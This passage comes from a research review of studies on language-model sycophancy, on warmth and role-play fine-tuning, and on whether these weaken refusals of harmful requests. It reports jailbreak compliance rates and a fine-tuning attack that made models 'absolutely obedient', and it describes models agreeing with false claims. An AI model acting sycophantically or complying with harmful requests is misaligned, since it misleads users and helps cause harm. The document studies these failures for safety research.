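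Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the human habit of saving face. As evidence, they note that GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of direct questions whose answer was yes, but only 63.6% of those whose answer was no. Mistral correctly answered 80.1% and 43.1%. This is weak evidence of politeness, because a habit of answering "yes" would have the same effect. The models also date from 2024, and two of the three are small.

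### Models that check less than people do

Shared understanding depends on people checking what others mean. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do the same. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. They then used a classifier to count three kinds of grounding act: requests for clarification, follow-up questions and brief acknowledgements such as "I understand".

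On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of messages and the model in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and the model never did.

Training on human or AI preferences seems to have contributed. The more of this training one version of Mistral went through, the less closely its use of grounding acts matched where people used them. In a popular preference dataset, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Preference training had a less consistent effect on how often models used each act. In one comparison, it reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages but increased acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%.

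Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up questions to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, but the model still asked them at different points than people did.

The headline figure is fairly weak evidence of whether a model will accept a false premise, because two of the three acts it covers do not challenge anything. The acknowledgements even include "Yes, and". Requests for clarification matter most in the case of the brother's supposed theft, and people rarely make them either. The models also date from 2023, so the rates may be quite different today.

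### Copying style

Later experiments found that models match their partners' style more closely than people do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models replace one speaker in existing dialogues from everyday conversations, films and radio interviews. In 79.2% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human replies had. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to act as assistants, generally copied less than versions that had only been pretrained, but they repeated more names.

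Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. For each feature of style, such as the use of a pronoun, the measure was

convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

A score of zero means the previous message made no difference. In English, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) scored 0.068 for common function words and its users scored 0.035. For nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users scored 0.141. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people in other datasets adapted to each other. The scores did not change consistently over the course of a conversation.

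Neither study measured whether the replies that copied most also agreed most. The comparison between types of model gives some reason to doubt that copying and agreement go together, since training a model to be an assistant generally reduced copying, while the preference training that often forms part of it can increase sycophancy. One of the largest differences between ChatGPT and its users was in negative words such as "not", but a reply can repeat a negative whether it agrees or disagrees. If a user writes that vaccines do not work, "No, they don't" agrees and "That is not true" disagrees, but both repeat the negative.

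Models also seem to copy wording differently from humans. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of players described things to each other over many rounds. Human pairs used shared wording in about 10% of turns in the first few rounds and in 30% or more by round 30. When the researchers matched human players who had never met, their wording barely overlapped. Pairs of model agents overlapped in at least 95% of turns whether or not they had played together. Their shared wording therefore came from writing alike, and there was no sign that it came from a relationship between them.

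A model can also adopt a user's outlook without copying the user's words or saying it agrees. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls this "perspective sycophancy" and treats it separately from agreement. Comparing harmful compliance with perspective sycophancy would be more useful than comparing it with a count of shared pronouns.

### Putting the same claim as a statement or a question

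If assertions propose additions to the common ground and questions do not, models should be more sycophantic in response to assertions. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they asserted or denied the claim, and in whether the belief belonged to "I" or "the user". With the original questions, this made 440 prompts.

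GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two model judges then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, scoring 24 percentage points lower on the grading scale than the other prompts. Beliefs ("I believe…") produced more sycophancy than plain statements, and convictions ("I am convinced…") produced slightly more than beliefs. Sycophancy was also higher when the belief was in the first person.

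The gap between questions and statements is easy to overstate. The median score was 1 out of 15, and ten in every eleven prompts were statements of some kind, so most statements drew very little sycophancy. The scoring also favours questions, because a neutral question reveals no opinion for the model to agree with, and a judge looking for excessive agreement will find less of it. Comparing different kinds of statement avoids most of this problem, but those differences are smaller.

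Rewriting the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never received the original statement. In terms of common ground, this removes the user's proposal before the model can accept it.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, dealt with the scoring problem by pushing models in both directions. They added remarks for or against an answer to 500 prompts from each of three datasets, and calculated

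S = log₁₀ [P(answer A | user favours A) ÷ P(answer A | user opposes A)],

with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model gave answer A ten times as often when the user favoured it. On moral dilemmas from an online forum, the average was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Scores generally rose as users sounded more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions, where it tended to move away from a very confident user.

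A much larger test complicates the link between certainty and agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no". Models agreed with sentences such as "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" more often than with the same sentences ending in "right?", by an average of 27.3 percentage points, and 103 of the 106 models showed this pattern. Some of the difference may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can consistently agree that either name might be better. But a gap of 20.6 points remained with a wording that made this reading less likely.

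Newer models are also more resistant to "right?". Compared with a neutral question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. But the same models usually gave way when the user stated the preference in a separate sentence. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with an increase in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request. A model that resists a familiar kind of pressure in testing may therefore still accept the same opinion when the user states it as background.

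### Beliefs and harmful help

These experiments support the first half of the hypothesis. Models often let a false or doubtful premise pass, sometimes even when they have the knowledge to correct it, and how a user introduces the premise affects whether they do. The experiments provide no direct evidence for the second half because they measured responses to claims about party policies, pasta and cat names, not whether accepting a premise weakens a refusal.

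The effect might not carry over, because developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and a request to break into an email account is recognizably harmful whatever the user has said about the owner. Dubois and colleagues also found less sycophancy on medical and mental-health topics than on hobbies and relationships, which may mean that models are more careful when the stakes are higher. But phrasing still mattered on those topics, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary.

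A direct test would keep the harmful request the same and change only how the user introduces the justification. The user would take the brother's theft for granted in one group of conversations, assert it in another, and ask whether it had happened in a third. If accepting a premise makes the model less likely to refuse, it should help with the break-in more often in the first two groups than in the third.

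## Experiments that train models to be warm or to play roles

Training experiments can measure false agreement and harmful compliance in the same model. Researchers fine-tune a model to be warmer, or to play a character, and compare it with the original on factual questions and harmful requests. In the best-known experiment, warm models made more mistakes but refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A later paper argues that warmth training also weakens refusals, but its results are mixed.

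### Five models trained to sound like a close friend

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online and used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies as though the user's closest friend had written it, while keeping the facts and meaning the same. They told GPT-4o to use reassurance, informal language and words such as "we". They also told it to validate the user's feelings, so the training changed slightly more than tone.

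The conversations came in equal numbers from six categories, one of which was refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals because a model fine-tuned without any might stop refusing. To check that the training had worked, they used the older model GPT-2 to calculate how much more likely each reply was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

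The original and warm models then answered questions from four tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and a set of questions about conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for model and test, the average rise was 7.43 points. In an example from the press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model says yes, and the warm one replies that there are "lots of differing opinions".

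The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, about 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

### How large the effect is

The paper's abstract reports that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives results for each combination of model and message type, averaged over the four tests. The error rate rose by at least 10 points in about a third of these combinations, nearly all of them involving Mistral-Small or Qwen. The largest rise was 27.5 points, for Qwen with a sad user who stated a false belief. GPT-4o's error rate never rose by much more than 8 points.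 The abstract's range therefore fits the worse combinations, and 7.43 points is a better guide to the typical effect. The press release also changes percentage points to per cent, describing "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the average increase relative to the original error rates was about 60%.

| Model | Rise in errors, plain question (points) | Rise in errors, sad user with a false belief (points) | AdvBench refusals before | AdvBench refusals after |
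|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 15.1 | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 10.2 | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.9 | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 27.5 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.9 | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The 11-point figure overstates the rise in sycophancy, because warm models also make more mistakes when the user states no false belief. In Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy analysis, warmth raised error rates by 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 points with one. The difference of about 3.4 points is due to greater agreement with the user, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy. On questions with no emotional or other added context, the false belief did not increase warmth's effect on errors for Llama 70B or Mistral-Small.

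The effect of a user's sadness also varied by model. It greatly widened the gap for Qwen and both versions of Llama, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small on questions without a false belief. A companion app built on one model could be much riskier for a distressed user than the same app built on another.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning on any style of data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the same conversations, with terse, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, such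 as how directly they answer.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training for it. In the earlier version of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper, the prompt lowered Llama 70B's error rate on plain questions by 4.4 percentage points but raised Qwen's by 4.1. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen's error rate rose by 9.3 points and Llama's barely changed.

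The experiment lacks a model trained on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions of them. They measured safety as the share of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset to which the model gave a safe response.

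| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy: original | Ordinary replies | Warm replies | Safe responses: original | Ordinary replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 73% | 76% | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Training on ordinary replies reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by at least as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the mismatch between casual, multi-turn training conversations and single factual questions. Training on warm replies led to fewer safe responses than training on ordinary ones in two models and more in the third, so warmth had no consistent effect on safety either.

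This result does not overturn the earlier one. If mismatched data had caused the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found, their cold models should have deteriorated too, and they mostly did not. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may have done enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their sycophancy test is inconclusive because the original models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases and had little room to get worse.

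Shi and colleagues also found that models usually became slightly less sycophantic when sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks were attached to test questions. Happy remarks produced the lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe responses in all six model versions tested. In the original Llama, happy remarks lowered that rate by 6.5 points, while angry and desperate remarks made DeepSeek's responses safer. A test that adds only distress to harmful requests could therefore miss a kind of friendliness that matters more.

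### Refusals after warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of bluntly worded harmful requests, to test whether the models would comply. Refusal rates hardly changed in any of the five models, and the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes the models' safety guardrails as intact.

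Four of the models already refused at least 95% of the requests, so a ceiling effect could hide a small drop in refusals. Mistral-Small is more informative because it refused only about half the requests before training, which left room for change in either direction. Its refusal rate stayed at about 52%, while its errors on plain questions rose by 15 points. This is strong evidence that warmth training can make a model less accurate without making it more willing to help with a plain harmful request.

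The test provides much less evidence about social pressure, because Ibrahim and colleagues added sadness, closeness and false beliefs to the factual questions but not to the harmful requests. The requests in AdvBench are very different from that of a user who tells a warm model about a cruel former partner and then asks how to access that person's messages.

Warmth training also seems to have made some models decline to answer less often. Llama 70B used a standard refusal phrase in 633 replies to medical questions before warmth training and in 50 afterwards. For Llama 8B the number fell from 708 to 56. Cold training slightly raised the number for Llama 70B, to 710. Ibrahim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am unable", so they may have missed refusals that a model worded more informally. The count also rose slightly for Mistral-Small and Qwen after warmth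 training, and declining a medical question is different from refusing to cause harm. But the drop in the Llama models is large enough that a careful study would test refusals on more than blunt criminal requests.

### The claim that warmth training weakens refusals

Cheung and Yang (2026) argue in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth makes models more likely to give harmful help, and that better training data can prevent this. They fine-tuned four small models: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

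The experiment put the low agreeableness in the user's messages, although the title could suggest that it made the assistant disagreeable. For example, a training conversation might begin with a user politely asking for help with a cover letter. In the rewritten version, the user might say that the letter is bad and that they don't want flattery, and the assistant stays calm and warm while helping. The idea is that a model trained only on pleasant exchanges learns warmth and compliance together, whereas blunt users give it examples of staying warm when a conversation is tense.

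Cheung and Yang's main test uses 300 harmful requests and counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of about 30 refusal phrases. Although they call this a jailbreak, the requests involve no trick or social pressure, so the score measures compliance with plain harmful requests.

Their first experiment compared four existing kinds of data, with 1,431 examples each. EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional experiences, and ESConv contains emotional support conversations. The third set followed an earlier method for selecting empathetic text. The fourth, from a collection called PersonaFuse, had disagreeable users. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew no recognized refusal.

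| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| ESConv | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Selected empathetic text | 78.0% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| PersonaFuse, disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

Some of the increases are very large, but they don't show the effect of warmth alone, because the datasets also differ in subject, length and quality, and there is no comparison with an equally large set of unemotional conversations. Keyword scoring may also exaggerate the increases. A model trained to chat like a sympathetic stranger might answer a request for bomb instructions with "Oh no, what happened?", which gives no instructions but also contains no standard refusal.

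The second experiment is a better test because every condition starts from the same online ChatGPT conversations. Cheung and Yang made three sets from them. The first has warm replies, made by following Ibrahim and colleagues' method. The second has blunt users and ordinary replies, and the third has blunt users and warm, calming replies.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
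|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.3% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary users, warm replies | 49.0% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% |
| Blunt users, ordinary replies | 35.7% | 32.3% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 41.3% | 26.7% | 42.3% | 27.7% |

Generic warmth training raised compliance in Qwen and SmolLM3 but greatly lowered it in Mistral and Llama, so the results do not support a general claim that warmth weakens refusals. Llama is a poor test of that claim because the original model already failed to refuse about 95% of the requests, which left little room for an increase. Cheung and Yang attribute this high rate to the model's minimal safety training.

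Training on warm replies to blunt users kept all four models warmer than the originals, and they complied less than they did after generic warmth training. But Qwen and SmolLM3 still complied slightly more than their original versions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement over generic warmth training was statistically significant only for Llama.

The users are blunt in both of the last two rows of the table, so comparing those rows better isolates the effect of warm replies. Switching from ordinary to warm, calming replies raised compliance by 24.3 points in SmolLM3, 5.7 in Qwen and 5.3 in Llama, and lowered it by 5.7 in Mistral. This is better evidence that warmth increases compliance than the comparison Cheung and Yang emphasize, but the results are inconsistent across models and depend on keyword scoring.

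### Problems with the proposed fix

When Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o write the warm, calming replies, they instructed it to refuse harmful requests where necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing. The replies may therefore have taught caution directly, even though Cheung and Yang present their method as a way to preserve safety without any explicit safety training. The instructions for the generic warm replies contained no similar directions, so the two sets differ in more than the user's manner.

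The choice of low agreeableness was also partly circular. In a pilot, Cheung and Yang trained Llama on ten datasets, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and picked the one that produced the lowest jailbreak rate. They then used the same model and benchmark in the main experiments. The best of ten results will usually look better than it is. Cheung and Yang acknowledge this and rely on the other three models as their main evidence. In the first experiment, Mistral improved by 16.3 points, but Qwen improved by only 4.0 and SmolLM3 by 2.3. With 300 requests, differences as small as the last two could easily be chance.

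The measurements also seem unstable. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen failed to refuse 51.0% of the requests in a third experiment, which used conversations about mental health, compared with 40.0% and 40.3% in the other two experiments. Cheung and Yang report using settings that should give the same answer each time. The unexplained difference of about 11 points is larger than the 8.7-point increase that generic warmth training produced in Qwen in the second experiment. In the third, the same training raised compliance by 23 points in Qwen, made little difference in Mistral and lowered compliance in the other two models.

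Cheung and Yang also tested the models on 265 prompts, most of which used attacks such as persuasion or bait-and-switch. Generic warmth training on the ChatGPT conversations raised the rate of harmful output only in SmolLM3. In Qwen, it lowered the rate from 78.5% to 32.1%. The scoring again counted any reply without a recognized refusal as harmful, and the published rates combine the attacks with 100 plain requests, so it is hard to tell from them whether warmth makes a model easier to persuade.

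Some of the improved replies are also odd. When asked for instructions for torture, the model trained with blunt users says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, but it invites the user to try again. In another example, a user spends five turns asking about a hacking tool, and the model repeats nearly the same general description each time. This avoids the harmful answer, but the model is no longer following the conversation.

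### Whether warmth and compliance are linked inside the model

Cheung and Yang looked for an explanation in the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. To find a "warmth direction", they took the average state for 100 emotionally supportive exchanges and subtracted the average for 100 neutral ones. To find a "compliance direction", they did the same with 100 harmful requests that the original Llama had answered and 54 that it had refused. In each case,

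v = (h₊ − h₋) ÷ ‖h₊ − h₋‖,

where h₊ and h₋ are the two averages and dividing by the length makes the directions comparable. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is then 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is high, making a model warmer should also push it towards compliance.

The average absolute cosine was 0.846 in the original Llama but between 0.028 and 0.074 in the other three models, so their directions were already almost perpendicular. Generic warmth training reduced it in all four models, to between 0.021 and 0.037. Training with blunt users and warm replies gave slightly lower values than generic warmth training in three models and a higher value in Qwen.

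These results do not fit the explanation well. Cheung and Yang propose that ordinary empathetic training ties warmth to compliance, but the connection weakened. After generic warmth training, the cosine between Qwen's warmth and compliance directions halved, while its compliance with harmful requests rose. They describe the probe as exploratory, and it does not explain why the models behaved differently. It also measures only existing directions, so a more direct experiment would change a model's internal state along one of them and then test refusals.

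### Why the two papers disagree

Researchers knew before either paper that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a similar but smaller effect.

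None of this data was designed to be warm. Qi and colleagues suggest that further training may undo some of the models' safety training, or that training them to be more helpful may conflict with it. Smaller batches of examples and higher learning rates, which make each training step change the model more, generally weakened safety more.

The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues used 0.00001 for the four models whose rate they could set directly, and tested those models after two passes through the data. Cheung and Yang used 0.0002, 20 times as high, and trained for up to five passes. Their models may have lost much more of what they learned in earlier training, whatever the tone of the replies. The second experiment did not include a model trained on ordinary users and ordinary replies, so it cannot separate this general loss from the effect of warmth.

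The models also started from different levels of safety. Ibrahim and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.9% of AdvBench requests, while Cheung and Yang's refused about 5% of theirs. Small models may also lose their refusals more easily, although Ibrahim and colleagues' small Llama did not.

The studies also scored replies differently. Ibrahim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each reply started to answer the request or showed willingness to do so, and its judgments matched those of each of two human raters 91.9% of the time. Cheung and Yang used keyword matching.

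Including refusals in the training data probably reduces harmful replies. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca, the rate of the most harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues kept refusals in their data, which might be one reason they found no change. But it cannot be the only reason, because Cheung and Yang also built their generic warm set from conversations balanced by type, and compliance still rose in two models.

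The experiments suggest that a developer can make a model warmer without weakening its resistance to blunt harmful requests, but careless fine-tuning for warmth can weaken it. It is still uncertain whether the warmth itself adds to the damage. The missing experiment would train a model on the same conversations with ordinary, warm and cold replies, at both learning rates, and use human-checked scores to compare responses to plain requests and to requests with social pressure.

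### Training models to play characters

Role-play training is closer than warmth training to the acceptance that improvisers practise. In the warmth experiments, the model remained an assistant and changed only its manner, whereas a model trained for role play has to adopt a fictional identity and answer as that character would.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, tested how role-play training affects refusals. They trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different character from the RoleBench dataset, and sent them the harmful requests in AdvBench. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, and the role-playing models refused 74.8% on average. In the paper's example, a model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, uses the character's playful tone to justify something harmful.

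Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The model that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of requests. The model for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, while those for Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the same questions with answers in a neutral voice, so some of the average drop in refusals may come from fine-tuning in general. But general forgetting would not easily explain why refusals dropped so much more for villains than for other characters.

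The size of the loss also depended on the model. In a smaller test with ten characters, role-play training reduced the AdvBench refusal rate from 98.5% to 76.4% in Llama 3, from 99.0% to 88.2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.4% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Against five technical jailbreaks, Llama's average refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, but Qwen's and Gemma's rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues think the rise may be because some of the attacks hide the request in a cipher or in computer code, which the role-playing models had become worse at decoding. A higher refusal rate in such a test can therefore mean that the model is less capable.

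The differences between characters matter more than the average for the hypothesis about cooperative design. Playing Queen Catherine was not nearly as harmful as playing Freddy Krueger, which suggests that accepting a role is not enough to weaken refusals. The models seem to have taken on some of what their character would be willing to do. A warm, agreeable character could therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether its training examples show someone who cares about other people or someone who never says no.

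Qi and colleagues tested an extreme version of the character who never refuses. They wrote ten harmless training examples in which the model calls itself "AOA" (Absolutely Obedient Agent) and cheerfully carries out ordinary instructions. After ten passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 87.3% of harmful requests, up from 0%. In Llama 2, the rate rose from 0% to 72.1% after five passes. The test requests also addressed the model as AOA and came with a system prompt that demanded obedience, but the increase came from the training, since that prompt had little effect on the original models.

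The result is the clearest case so far of a cooperative identity leading to harmful compliance, but that identity is obedient rather than warm. It also comes from a deliberate attack on models from 2023. Still, it shows that harmless training examples can teach a model to put the user's instructions above its other rules.

Neither experiment quite tests "yes, and". Training on RoleBench teaches a model a character's voice and knowledge, and the AdvBench requests include no scene for the model to accept or extend. A closer test would still be to train matched models, one on "yes, and" exchanges and the other on ordinary dialogue. The test could include the same harmful request inside and outside a story. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers part of the design, since it keeps the user's question fixed and changes only the character of the training reply, for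 example from evil to sycophantic.

Developers can reduce the cost of role-play training. Zhao and colleagues score each training answer y to a question x in two ways:

role score = log [P(y | x, role prompt) ÷ P(y | x)]

unsafe score = log [P(y | x, role prompt with unsafe instructions) ÷ P(y | x)].

The method flags an example as risky if the unsafe score is higher, even if the example looks harmless. It flagged 41.3% of Gaston's examples and 19.7% of Stephen Hawking's. During training, it penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour on the flagged examples. With this method, Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench was 92.5%, compared with 76.4% without it, and the model scored just as well on role play. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, at least for these characters.

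*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) finds that safety training makes models less convincing when they play villains or morally ambiguous characters. This fits the results for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, since playing a villain well requires a model to produce some of the language and attitudes that safety training discourages.

Other kinds of character training can improve safety. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains models to respond to Big Five personality statements in ways that fit beneficial traits, without showing them any harmful requests, on the hypothesis that a stable character will generalize better than memorized refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of preferences and, in some versions, the reasons behind them. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers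 than the original to requests disguised as maths problems. Neither the original nor the trained models gave harmful answers to the undisguised requests. But two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in a separate test where the model acted as an agent.

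## Experiments that give models an agreeable personality by instruction

Describing a personality in the system prompt takes much less compute than retraining, so researchers can compare hundreds of personas on the same model. They mostly find that agreeable personas go along with a user's opinions more than disagreeable ones do, yet produce less harmful output. The difference in harmful output seems to depend on how the prompts describe agreeableness, since many also include instructions to be kind or moral.

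### Agreeing with the user's opinions

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* is by far the largest of these experiments. Its researchers wrote 275 short character descriptions, ranging from a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling firms to a monk who prays for an end to the world's suffering. Each of 13 small models filled in a 40-item questionnaire for every character, which was used to score the character's agreeableness from 0 to 1. Each model then played each character and responded to 4,950 messages. In a typical message, a user says that schools should abolish grades and invites the model to agree. Agreement scored 1, a partial answer 0.5 and disagreement 0.

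Nine of the 13 models agreed with users more when they played more agreeable characters. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87, where 1 would mean that agreement rose in a perfectly straight line with agreeableness. But the differences were small. Llama's average score was 0.09 for the more agreeable half of the characters and 0.01 for the other half, and none of the nine models had a gap wider than 0.082.

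The abstract overstates the largest effect. It reports a Cohen's d of 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B, but the results tables list 0.46 for that model, and their highest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. OLMo's two averages were only 0.06 apart, but its d is high because the scores within each half varied little.

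None of this shows that an agreeable persona is worse than no persona. Llama scored 0.36 when it answered as an ordinary assistant and averaged 0.05 across all the characters. In each of the nine models, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users less than the plain assistant did. The line that best fits Llama's results is

agreement = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness,

so a character with the maximum agreeableness of 1 would be expected to score 0.24, still below the plain assistant. This does not hold everywhere. In OLMo 3 7B, the line passes the plain assistant's score of 0.12 at an agreeableness of about 0.65, so a very agreeable character might make that model more sycophantic.

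The researchers think that a definite character may help a model keep its position when a user pushes an opinion. The scoring suggests another explanation, because an assistant with no character often hedges, and even "partially disagree" scored 0.5. A model that partially disagreed with 72% of the messages and rejected the rest would score 0.36. If a character with strong views turned those partial disagreements into full ones, the score would fall to 0, even though the original answers were hardly sycophantic.

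A program scored each reply by reading the label that models had to put at the start, such as "AGREE" or "DISAGREE". If the label was missing, the program searched the rest of the reply for keywords. This method is probably more reliable than searching for refusal phrases, because the models had been told which words to use. But the appendix that is supposed to compare the program's labels with human ones describes only the automatic procedure.

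Sycophancy is also hard to tell from sincere agreement in this test. A therapist character may support a user's view on mental health because a therapist would hold that view anyway. Bhalla and Gligorić avoided this problem in *SWAY* by having the user argue each side in turn, but here the user argues only one.

The four exceptions have different explanations. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B rated most of the characters as about equally agreeable, which left little variation to correlate with agreement. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, distinguished between the characters but agreed slightly less often when it played the agreeable ones. Gemma was also the only model that clearly agreed more when it played a character, with agreement rising from 0.37 to an average of 0.59.

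### Whether a well-trained model resists the persona

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a persona's effect depends on how firmly developers trained the underlying model. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite, which they describe as having lighter alignment training. Five of the personas they tested were each high in one Big Five trait, and a sixth was a sceptic. The agreeable prompt told the model to "build on others' ideas" and to prefer consensus over conflict, which makes it the closest of these prompts to "yes, and". Each model then responded to 20 false claims that a user stated confidently.

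| Persona | False claims Claude accepted | False claims Nova accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Open to experience | 3 (15%) | 9 (45%) |
| Conscientious | 3 (15%) | 8 (40%) |
| Extraverted | 3 (15%) | 10 (50%) |
| Agreeable | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) |
| Neurotic | 4 (20%) | 9 (45%) |
| Sceptical | 3 (15%) | 1 (5%) |

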